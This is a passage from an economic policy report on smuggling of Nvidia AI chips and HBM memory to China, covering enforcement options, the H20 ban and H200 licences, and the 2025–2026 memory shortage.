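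The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. Senators from both parties then questioned him about smuggling and the sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Republican senator has asked for the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. The letters matter because a company that received a specific warning can hardly rely on its general lack of information about resellers.

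The defence is more convincing for small orders than for large ones. Megaspeed's contracts came to $13.3 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls*, and a supplier can afford to investigate a customer of that size thoroughly. Nvidia announced expanded export-control programmes on 30 November, including mandatory tracking of chips for some foreign customers, as Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*.

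### Stricter checks on customers

Sellers could ask customers for evidence that is harder to fake than a signed declaration or a row of boxes, such as records of electricity use. If a server costs $400,000 and draws 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers, which need about 62 megawatts to run. A customer operating them would have a contract with a power company and large monthly bills. Replicas in a warehouse would not produce such bills, although the bills cannot prove that every server is present.

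The people who approve a sale should also not depend on it for their income. A seller could let its compliance staff block an order even if a director objects, or hire an outside firm to review orders from its largest customers. The outside firm would still have some dependence on the seller, which chooses and pays it. Regulators could reduce this problem by choosing the firm themselves and charging the seller.

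Voluntary checks also put careful sellers at a disadvantage. A server maker that refuses a suspicious customer may lose the sale to a competitor that asks fewer questions, and the chips may reach China anyway. A legal duty to check customers that applies to every seller removes much of this disadvantage.

### More inspectors or heavier penalties

The government has been raising penalties, and the think tank CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that pending legislation could increase fines further. The model of the smuggler's calculation suggests that the government would do better to catch more smuggling than to raise penalties further. With a legal price of $30,000, a black-market price of $45,000, handling costs of $3,000, a $50,000 penalty and a 5% chance of interception, the expected profit is $7,250 per chip. Doubling the penalty reduces the profit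 to $4,750, while doubling the chance of interception reduces it to $2,500, because the smuggler also loses the chip more often.

At a black-market price of $90,000, the expected profit starts at $50,000, and doubling the chance of interception only reduces it to $43,000. Neither measure would deter many people at that price, although more inspections would still limit how much a scheme could deliver. If each shipment has a 5% chance of exposing a scheme, an average of 19 get through before one exposes it (0.95 ÷ 0.05). At 10%, the average is nine. This assumes that investigators stop the scheme as soon as they discover it, which looks optimistic given the recent cases.

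### Rewards for informants

Large smuggling schemes need many helpers, any of whom could inform the authorities. The New York indictment mentions executives at Company-1, several brokers and a logistics firm, and someone must have made the thousands of replicas. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill to pay informants 10–30% of the fines collected in cases they help to uncover. Someone whose information led to a $100 million fine would receive $10–30 million, far more than a warehouse worker or a junior manager could hope to earn from the smuggling.

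Rewards of this kind work best against established companies that can pay a fine. A shell company usually has no assets left by the time investigators reach it, so there would be no money to share with the informant. A fixed minimum reward would help, at some cost to the taxpayer. Informants abroad may also lose their jobs or face prosecution at home, and American law can do little to protect them.

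A tip is useful only if somebody follows it up, and Texas Instruments only partly followed up the photographs of boxes supposedly bound for Russia. A reward scheme would not be a cheap substitute for staff, because BIS would need investigators to sort the good tips from the mistaken and malicious ones.

### Analysis of trade data

Trade records are already available and cost little to examine. They helped American chipmakers find suspicious customers in the Russian trade, and analysts could do the same for AI servers by comparing each company's imports with the data centres it is known to operate.

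They would need records of individual companies. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, so $2.5 billion of purchases spread over two years could easily go unnoticed in a country's totals. The same purchases by one little-known company would stand out. False labels weaken the method, and the data often arrive months late, so it is more useful for deciding where to inspect than for stopping a particular shipment.

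### The cost to honest buyers

Most companies that buy AI servers in Southeast Asia probably intend to use them there, and every new check delays them and adds to their costs. Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department now emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry, which makes the rules harder to follow. Large companies can hire lawyers to interpret the rules, but a small distributor may stop selling to a whole region because it can't tell which customers are safe.

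Much of the cost of a check does not depend on the size of the order. If a site visit costs $20,000 and a B300 server about $620,000 at the legal price, the visit adds 0.4% to the cost of an order of eight servers but 3.2% to an order of one. This is a reason to exempt small buyers, as Taiwan's eight-server threshold does, but the threshold also lets a smuggler avoid visits by keeping each order small. Counting all recent orders by companies with the same owners toward the threshold would make this harder without burdening a laboratory that buys a single machine, though sellers would have to share customer information with the government or with each other.

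## The H20 ban and the H200 licences

Stricter enforcement makes smuggling more expensive. A government can also try to make it less profitable by letting people buy similar chips legally. US policy on two Nvidia chips is a rough test of this approach. The United States stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Since January 2026, exporters have also been able to apply on easier terms for licences to sell the H200 to China. The H200 performs about six times as well as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*.

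### Smuggling after the H20 ban

In May 2025, about a month after the H20 ban, several Chinese distributors began selling Nvidia's B200 to suppliers of data centres, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). The B200 is much better than the H20 and had never been legal to export to China. The *Financial Times* examined sales contracts and company filings and concluded that smugglers brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips into China in the three months after the ban. Nvidia responded that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) reported.

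A company in Anhui province and its affiliates sold nearly $400 million of B200 racks at $489,000 each from mid-May, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. If each rack held eight chips, as a standard server does, a B200 cost about $61,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 B200s, the equivalent of 41,000 H100s.

Banning a weak chip can plausibly increase smuggling of stronger ones. A company that can no longer buy H20s legally needs a replacement, and if it buys illegally, it has little reason to choose a weak chip. Smugglers also have good reason to carry the best chips available, because a box of B200s is worth far more than a box of H20s and is no harder to hide.

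### Other explanations

The B200 was still new in spring 2025, so its sales in China would probably have grown even without the H20 ban. Some of the smuggled servers must also have been ordered before the ban. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China between late April and mid-May, and an order for advanced chips usually takes about half a year to fill. The ban may still have affected where those servers went or how quickly they left. The Anhui company's racks also came from Supermicro, so the two figures may partly cover the same machines. The *Financial Times* found no evidence that Supermicro was involved in smuggling them.

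Traders had another reason to hurry. A broader US rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to most countries, was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. The government did not announce that it was dropping the rule until 13 May.

It is unclear whether smuggling increased after the H20 ban. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. At $30,000 each, that is about $1.05 billion a quarter, roughly what the *Financial Times* found for the three months after the ban. The newspaper counted only sales it could document, so the true figure for those months was presumably higher, but nobody has a comparable count for the months before. Journalists may also have found more sales because they were looking harder. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 cannot show whether smuggling increased, because it assumes that the ban increased sales.

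### The H20's return

If a lack of H20s had caused the surge, smuggling should have declined after 14 July 2025, when Nvidia announced that the US government would let it resume sales. There is little evidence on whether it did. C4ADS found 56 banned chips in Chinese government records from the following months, but these show little about demand from large companies. Reported prices from those months are too scattered to show a trend.

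Legal supply also barely recovered after the United States reversed the ban, because the Chinese authorities soon discouraged companies from buying the H20.

Even plentiful H20s would have satisfied only some buyers. The H20 has fast memory but a slow processor, with about a fifteenth of a B200's raw computing power, so it is much better at running finished models than at training new ones. Its return might have reduced smuggling by companies that run chatbots for customers, but not by companies training the largest models.

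### The terms of the H200 rule

The H200 is a better test because many developers would accept it for training. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it if the United States received 25% of the value. The licensing rule and a tariff to collect the payment took effect on 15 January 2026, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

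Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse any application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The main conditions are:

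- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from similar or better chips meant for them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

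The rule kept the presumption of refusal for shipments from third countries, transfers within China and sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25%, on their way to China.

The cap is fairly loose. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow about a million to go to China. The first condition could matter more, because in a worldwide shortage almost any sale to China would delay an American order. The rule would then cut off China's legal supply just as black-market prices were rising.

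### Licences without deliveries

In January 2026 China agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had still not sold any there (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). By mid-May the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in all. None of the chips had arrived, because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

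A few deliveries followed. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so these H200s brought in less than $1 billion. At $30,000 each, that is at most about 32,000 chips, or 4% of the number approved by May.

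By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, a sixth of the data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for August to October. The company does not seem to expect a quick solution. Its forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

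### Why Beijing holds the chips back

Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already saying in January that China was "rejecting" the H200. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay in shipments to Chinese security concerns and US export rules. AsiaOne points to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on US technology.

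China also has an industry to protect. Its chipmakers had 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia could win back many of those sales with hundreds of thousands of legal H200s. Smuggled chips are a smaller threat because they are expensive and have no official support. This may be why Chinese officials tolerate the dealers while holding up legal imports.

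China is therefore now causing part of the scarcity itself. A licensed company that moved its H200s from Hong Kong to the mainland without Beijing's approval would be evading a Chinese restriction, which the United States cannot lift.

Prices in mainland China are consistent with continued scarcity. On 21 October a university's procurement record listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $60,000) each. By late October one quote for an eight-chip H200 server was roughly three times its level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), though perhaps nobody paid that price. The United States had legalised the chip during that year, but so few legal chips had arrived that the increase is not evidence that legal sales fail to undercut smugglers. The increase does suggest that dealers did not expect the Hong Kong stockpile to cross the border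 soon, since they would otherwise have hurried to sell their own stock before the price fell.

### Licensed buyers with empty offices

Some approved buyers look questionable. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026) describes a visit by the *New York Times* reporters to the registered address of New Matrix, which the United States had approved to build H200s into AI computers. They found an empty grey shell in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The company was 17 months old and did not appear in the building's directory.

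According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, a second approved company also had an empty office, and executives of the two companies often had links to firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. Mills reports that Chinese corporate records connect New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund that the Commerce Department itself blacklisted in 2024. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told the *Times* that she doubted that the department or Nvidia was properly checking whether buyers followed the licence terms.

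A company may work somewhere other than its registered office, so an empty one does not prove fraud. But the application must describe security at the place that will receive the chips, so officials should have known where that was. New Matrix also builds computers for others to use, so its approval reveals little about who will end up with the chips. The number of chips allotted to it is not public.

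### The case for legal sales

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the H200 rule by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The official case for the rule had little to do with smuggling. Nvidia called the policy a "thoughtful balance", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

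Supporters can also argue that few people will pay a smuggler's premium for a chip that Nvidia will sell them with a warranty. Events in 2023 lend this some support. Epoch AI notes that a CNAS analysis late that year, soon after the ban on the A800 and H800, suggested that smuggling was still fairly low. Reporters found widespread smuggling in 2024, although worldwide demand for AI chips was also growing quickly.

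How far legal sales undercut smugglers depends partly on the 25% tariff. In the earlier example, a smuggler who buys a chip for $30,000 and faces a 5% chance of interception breaks even at about $37,400. If Nvidia passes on the whole tariff, a legal chip costs about the same, at $37,500, and the legal seller's only advantages are the warranty and the lack of legal risk. Doubling the chance of interception to 10% raises the smuggler's break-even price to about $42,200, which makes the legal chip cheaper again. Legal sales would therefore work better alongside strict enforcement than as a substitute for it.

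The US government also learns from licence applications who is buying the chips and who will use them remotely, information it does not get when servers are smuggled. But officials have to check what applicants tell them, and the applications cover only the licensed chips, so a company with 75,000 legal H200s could still buy smuggled B300s.

### The case against

A group of Democratic senators objected that H200 sales could help China's military, hackers and manufacturers. They care more about how much computing power China gets than how it arrives. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, because it has the same processor as the H100 with more memory. The chips waiting in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Letting them in would substantially increase China's computing power even if smuggling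 stopped immediately.

Opponents also doubt that smuggling would stop, because the best chips remain banned. Companies competing with American laboratories want B300s, and may still want them even if they own H200s.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Let *Q* be the computing power that China buys legally, and *r* the amount of smuggled computing power that buyers give up for each unit they buy legally. Smuggling then falls by *rQ*, and China's total rises by (1 − *r*)*Q*. If *Q* is 600,000 H100-equivalents and *r* is 0.3, smuggling falls by 180,000 and China still gains 420,000. For any *r* between 0 and 1, legal sales both shrink the black market and add to China's computing power. A government that mainly wants to limit China's computing power should therefore oppose the sales unless *r* is close to 1, while one that mainly wants to weaken smuggling networks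 could support them at a much lower *r*.

### Measuring the effect

Nobody has measured *r*, and nobody can do so for the H200 until large numbers of licensed chips reach users in China. The following data would then help:

| Measurement | If legal H200s replace smuggled chips | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an H200 in China, compared with abroad | Falls to about 1.25 times | Also falls to about 1.25 times |
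| Price of a B300 in China, compared with abroad | Falls | Stays high |
| Smuggled computing power | Falls | Changes little |
| China's total computing power | Rises by less than the legal deliveries | Rises by about as much as the legal deliveries |

The H200's price would not help decide between the two positions, because plentiful legal supply would lower it in either case. The B300's price is more informative, but it could mislead without a count of smuggled B300s. If the price and the number smuggled both fall, buyers have probably switched to legal chips. If the price falls but the number rises, smuggling has probably become easier.

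Researchers would need the prices buyers paid, preferably weekly, because sellers can triple their quotes without making a sale. They could track volumes through public tenders and the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade.

The November 2026 rule on remote access will make prices harder to interpret this winter. It could raise B300 prices in China by pushing companies that rented chips abroad towards smugglers, even if legal H200s were reducing demand for B300s.

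The best test of whether legal chips replace smuggled ones would come if Beijing released the Hong Kong stockpile. That would add as many as 600,000 H200s to the Chinese market from a known date without directly affecting the supply of smuggled B300s. A fall in B300 prices over the following weeks would then be good evidence that the legal chips had replaced some of the smuggled ones. The test would fail if Beijing tightened customs checks at the same time, which it might well do to keep control over who gets the chips.

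## The memory shortage of 2025–2026

Governments caused the scarcity of Nvidia chips in China. Ordinary memory became scarce almost everywhere from late 2025 without any ban, because AI companies outbid other buyers. HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors, was also scarce worldwide, and the United States had restricted its sale to China since December 2024. The two kinds of memory therefore allow a comparison between a product that was only expensive and a similar one that was also restricted.

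### How AI companies took the supply

Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same kind of silicon wafer, so making more of one usually leaves less capacity for the other. HBM also needs more silicon per bit. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron acknowledge that they favour HBM, and SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, has moved furthest towards it. By 2027 one Nvidia processor could contain 384 gigabytes of HBM, as much memory as a dozen well-equipped personal computers.

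HBM explains only part of the shortage, because cloud companies wanted ordinary memory too. In late 2025 they were ordering standard memory modules for the many general-purpose servers they were building alongside their AI servers, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that more such orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI alone reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, but it may take fewer.

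### Prices and forecasts

DDR5 is the current standard for memory in personal computers and servers. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that customers with contracts paid $8.70 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in October 2025 and $48 by September 2026. Forecasters at first underestimated how fast prices would rise. In early January 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) predicted that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter. Four weeks later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast to 90–95%.

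Prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecasts for each quarter of 2027:

| Quarter | TrendForce's forecast rise in conventional DRAM prices over the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
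| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 | 0–5% each |

Together, the 2027 forecasts imply that prices will end the year 8–31% higher than they began it. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028.

Memory sellers expect a longer shortage. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that assembles memory modules, does not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028, and SK Hynix until 2030. These companies know their production plans better than outsiders do, but they also benefit when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because worried customers sign long contracts.

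One of TrendForce's forecasts suggests that prices cannot keep rising for long. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rose by 50%. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, but the amount left for everything except memory would fall from $53 to $48. Memory is of little use without processors and buildings, so cloud companies would probably cut their memory orders before letting other spending fall like this. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of DRAM revenue in 2027, though it still expects growth of 69%.

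### A small premium for brokers

On 27 November 2026, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market, where buyers pay the day's price without a contract, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026), a report by the South Korean news site iNews24. That was 26% more than the September contract price. Team Group's head put the usual gap between spot and contract prices at 30–50%. In the car-chip shortage, by contrast, brokers typically charged 10 to 20 times the normal price.

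The difference arose because memory makers raised their own prices. Worldwide DRAM revenue grew from $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the makers collected most of the kind of profit that brokers had made in 2021. That left much less profit for anyone who resold an allocation. Customers paid high prices either way, but a high price that the maker charges openly is lawful and gives smugglers little to exploit.

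### Who lost access

At the end of 2025 the largest cloud companies and the leading computer and phone brands had steady stocks of memory, but module assemblers and makers of business servers were running short, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). Small device makers fared worst. Pritchard's *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Purism, an American maker of phones and laptops, was buying as few as five chips at a time and had turned to eBay.

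The head of the Dutch phone maker Fairphone said in a Reuters investigation that memory made up almost 60% of the cost of parts in phones priced around $400, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*. He considered supply a bigger problem than price. The Chinese technology site 快科技's *没有配额就出局！内存荒持续至2027年* (2026) reports him saying that a company without an allocation is out of the market whatever it offers to pay. The Finnish phone maker Jolla designed two circuit boards, one for a package that combines memory with storage and one for separate chips, so that it could build phones with whichever it could find.

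The laptop maker Framework placed non-cancellable orders before it knew the final price, the delivery date or even the capacity of the chips. Such orders give chipmakers a truer picture of demand than the cancellable ones of 2021, because a buyer has little reason to place the same order with three distributors if it must pay for all three. But the small firm bears the loss if prices collapse before its chips arrive.

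Contracts did not guarantee delivery either. Team Group's head said the company could not get enough chips under its contracts and had to buy the rest on the spot market. It could afford to, since its gross margin rose to 49.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Phone makers were less able to pay high prices. The research firm Counterpoint expected worldwide phone shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026, and IDC, another research firm, expected a fall of 16.7%.

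Hoarding is harder to prove. CSIS says the largest AI and cloud companies are storing up future capacity, but they are also building data centres that will need it. There is better evidence from China, where cloud companies sharply cut their 2027 orders for storage drives, citing high stocks, difficulty getting AI processors and slow income from AI. Some had evidently bought more storage than they could use.

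### Fake and second-hand memory

Counterfeiters benefited from expensive memory even though brokers' premiums were small, because their goods cost them almost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces, impacting company sales* mentions DDR5 modules with dummy chips made of plastic or fibreglass. A buyer discovers this fraud when the computer fails to start. Other counterfeits on Chinese marketplaces had the same circuit boards and metal covers as genuine modules from G.Skill and V-Color. They may contain working second-hand chips, which would make them much harder to detect, but V-Color had not examined any. The company had noticed lower sales to certain customers.

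In March 2026, after a complaint from a trademark owner, Hong Kong Customs (2026) seized about 14,000 suspected counterfeit hard disks and 3,000 memory cards worth about HK$25 million in total from a distributor. These products store data permanently and are not DRAM, so the case shows only that counterfeiters were active in a neighbouring market.

Second-hand chips can be legal. Some phone makers have put reconditioned memory into new phones, according to *Fabricantes de smartphones estão a usar memória RAM reciclada* (Tróia, 2026). A workshop removes the chip from an old device and replaces the tiny balls of solder underneath, so that a factory can mount it again. This adds to the supply of working memory and becomes fraud only when somebody sells the chip or the phone as entirely new. Jolla tests every batch it receives to make sure the chips did not come from old devices. Purism can hardly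 do the same with an order of five chips, because testing would use up much of it.

Finished products may also have become a source of chips. In late November 2026 a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $675 in American shops. The kit contains sixteen 16-gigabit chips, which would have cost $768 at the September contract price. Shops were probably still selling kits made with chips bought for less, which would also explain why retail prices were rising while spot prices had dipped slightly. Until retail prices caught up, a manufacturer without an allocation could save money by buying kits and removing the chips.

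### The Hong Kong car seizure

On 28 July 2026, officers at the Shenzhen Bay crossing found about 225,000 undeclared chips in the boot of a car leaving Hong Kong. Hong Kong Customs (2026) valued them at about HK$6.25 million and charged the driver and his passenger. If convicted, they face up to seven years in prison and a fine of HK$2 million.

The department did not say what kind of chips they were. Its valuation averages about HK$28 ($3.60) per chip, less than half the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip even before most of the price rise, so the car was probably not full of DDR5. The seizure looks much like the earlier Hong Kong cases, in which smugglers seem mainly to have been avoiding tax, and it is weak evidence that the memory shortage created a new trade.

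Chinese buyers can import most ordinary memory legally, so a smuggler could avoid the import tax but could not earn the large premium that a ban creates.

### HBM attached to cheap processors

HBM does offer that premium. A Shenzhen broker said that one stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, sold in China for about $4,000 in November 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays this account from an investigation by the technology news site The Information. EconoTimes gives a TrendForce forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the newer HBM4 in 2027, or roughly $860–1,580 for a 36-gigabyte stack. The Chinese price for HBM3E was about 2.5 to 4.6 times that.

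Traders reportedly exploit a gap in the American rule, which restricts HBM sold by itself. If HBM is in a package whose main function is processing, whether the package needs a licence depends on the processor's performance. Traders have HBM packaged with processors too weak to need a licence, send the packages to China through Hong Kong, and remove the memory there. Many stacks break in the process. At $1,600 a stack, a trader could lose 60% of them and still recover the cost of the memory, though not the cost of packaging and transport.

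Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* asks whether a technically legal export is smuggling. The answer may depend on what counts as the package's main function. A trader can point out that the product contains a working processor, but an American official could reply that nobody intends to use the processor and that the package is really a container for memory. If the official is right, the trade belongs to the black market. Otherwise, the export itself is lawful, although anyone who hides the packages from Chinese customs still breaks Chinese law.

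The demand comes largely from buyers of Huawei's AI chips. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory because Chinese companies cannot make enough HBM. A typical AI chip uses six to eight HBM stacks, which would cost $24,000–32,000 at the smugglers' price, according to *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026). The memory alone would cost about as much as a complete H200 at the $30,000 legal price assumed earlier.

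The United States could close much of the gap by judging packages on their memory as well as their processors, though this would mean more licence applications for honest designers who use HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix, which say they comply with the export rules, could also look more closely at who receives HBM. When every stack is already promised, a large order from an unknown firm with an uncompetitive processor should be easy to notice.

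### Whether illicit trade rose

The incentive to counterfeit memory clearly rose, and counterfeiters probably responded, but the increase is hard to measure. G.Skill's representative said that fakes of its modules had always existed, and journalists now have a reason to write about fakes they would once have ignored. V-Color's lost sales are better evidence of growth than the number of articles, but they are based on one company's impression.

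Accounts of the HBM trade also differ. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* says the technique has begun to catch on, while TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* calls it an old trick. TechRadar also points out that The Information's report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or seizures, and nobody has published an estimate of the trade's size. The jump in price to $4,000 does not show whether the trade grew. A higher price makes smuggling more attractive, but the price would have fallen if deliveries had grown faster than demand. Huawei's request to its customers is stronger evidence of growth, because it brought new buyers into the market.

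### New factories

More production would lower prices for every buyer and leave counterfeiters with fewer desperate customers, but it would take years. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start operating, and its first chips then take months to produce and test. Samsung says it cannot raise output quickly because building factories and installing equipment takes time.

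Micron is building two factories in Idaho that will open in 2027 at the earliest, and plans another in New York. SK Hynix's new plants in South Korea and the United States are unlikely to relieve the shortage before late 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix together plan to spend more than $500 billion on new facilities in South Korea over the coming years. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School does not expect new factories to produce in volume until late 2027 or 2028.

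Existing factories can help sooner. Three smaller Taiwanese makers, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, are selling older types of memory that the large companies have neglected. Their DRAM revenue rose by 49–74% in the third quarter of 2026, but part of that increase came from higher prices, and together they earned only about 3% of the industry's revenue. American trade associations have urged the government to find more capacity. Memory makers could, for example, convert other chipmakers' factories.

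The large companies may also find it worthwhile to move some capacity back to ordinary memory. Ordinary DDR5 already sells for $48 per 16 gigabits, or $3 per gigabit, which is the bottom of TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027. HBM also needs more silicon and costly packaging, so makers may now earn more per wafer from some ordinary memory. HBM contracts will limit how quickly they can switch.

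### What subsidies can do

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip factories. Micron received more than $6 billion for its three projects, and SK Hynix stands to receive more than $450 million. If Micron's factories cost $15–20 billion each, the subsidy covers about 10–13% of their total cost. Micron earned $39.8 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, so $6 billion is about two weeks of its DRAM revenue.

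A company in that position does not need public money to build a factory, so the subsidy probably has more influence on where the factory goes. Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States and expects government support to help raise that share to 10% over the next decade. This would protect American buyers somewhat against a disruption in Asia, but it won't end the present shortage. Subsidies could add more to supply during a slump, when makers would otherwise cancel their projects.

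### The fear of overcapacity

Memory makers have good reason to build less capacity than their customers want. Shih warns that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, names overcapacity as a risk of the current investment. A factory approved at today's prices may open in 2028, when TrendForce expects prices to be falling.

Building too much also costs a maker more than building too little. A maker that builds too little loses some sales, but its existing factories earn more on every chip. One that builds too much has an expensive new factory and earns less from its old ones. Each of the three large companies can see this without consulting the others, so all three may build less than a fully competitive industry would.

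### Long-term contracts

Long-term contracts reduce this risk. A customer that promises to buy a certain quantity for several years gives the maker some assurance that it can sell a new factory's output. SK Hynix has contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. It considers its DRAM and HBM output effectively sold through 2029, including deals still under negotiation.

Everyone else then has to share what is left. Suppose makers produce 100 units and sell 50 under long-term contracts. The next year they produce 110 and sell 80 under contract. Output has risen by 10%, but the amount on the open market has fallen by 40%, from 50 to 30.

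This may explain why some forecasts seem to contradict each other. TrendForce expects total memory shipments to grow in the last quarter of 2026. Yet *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over two to three quarters. The module maker Apacer has warned of a 70% fall in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%*). These forecasts can all be right if the predicted declines refer to the supply left for buyers without large contracts. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, also expects the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as makers sign more of these contracts.

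A contract removes both chips and a buyer from the open market, so it does not create a shortage by itself. Other buyers lose out when the contract holder takes more than it would have bought at the market price. Price ceilings make this more likely, because a cloud company whose price is capped has less reason to economise. These ceilings now cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy. The North American cloud companies also sought more memory after signing their contracts, so they still competed with small buyers for the remaining supply.

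A price ceiling far below the spot price could also bring back the broker's margin, because a company with a contract could resell its chips at a profit.

### Antitrust complaints and government responses

*AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain* (Yu, 2026) reports that the price rises had become an antitrust issue across the supply chain by July 2026. High prices are generally lawful, and so is favoring customers who sign large contracts, but an agreement between competitors to raise prices or limit output would generally be illegal.

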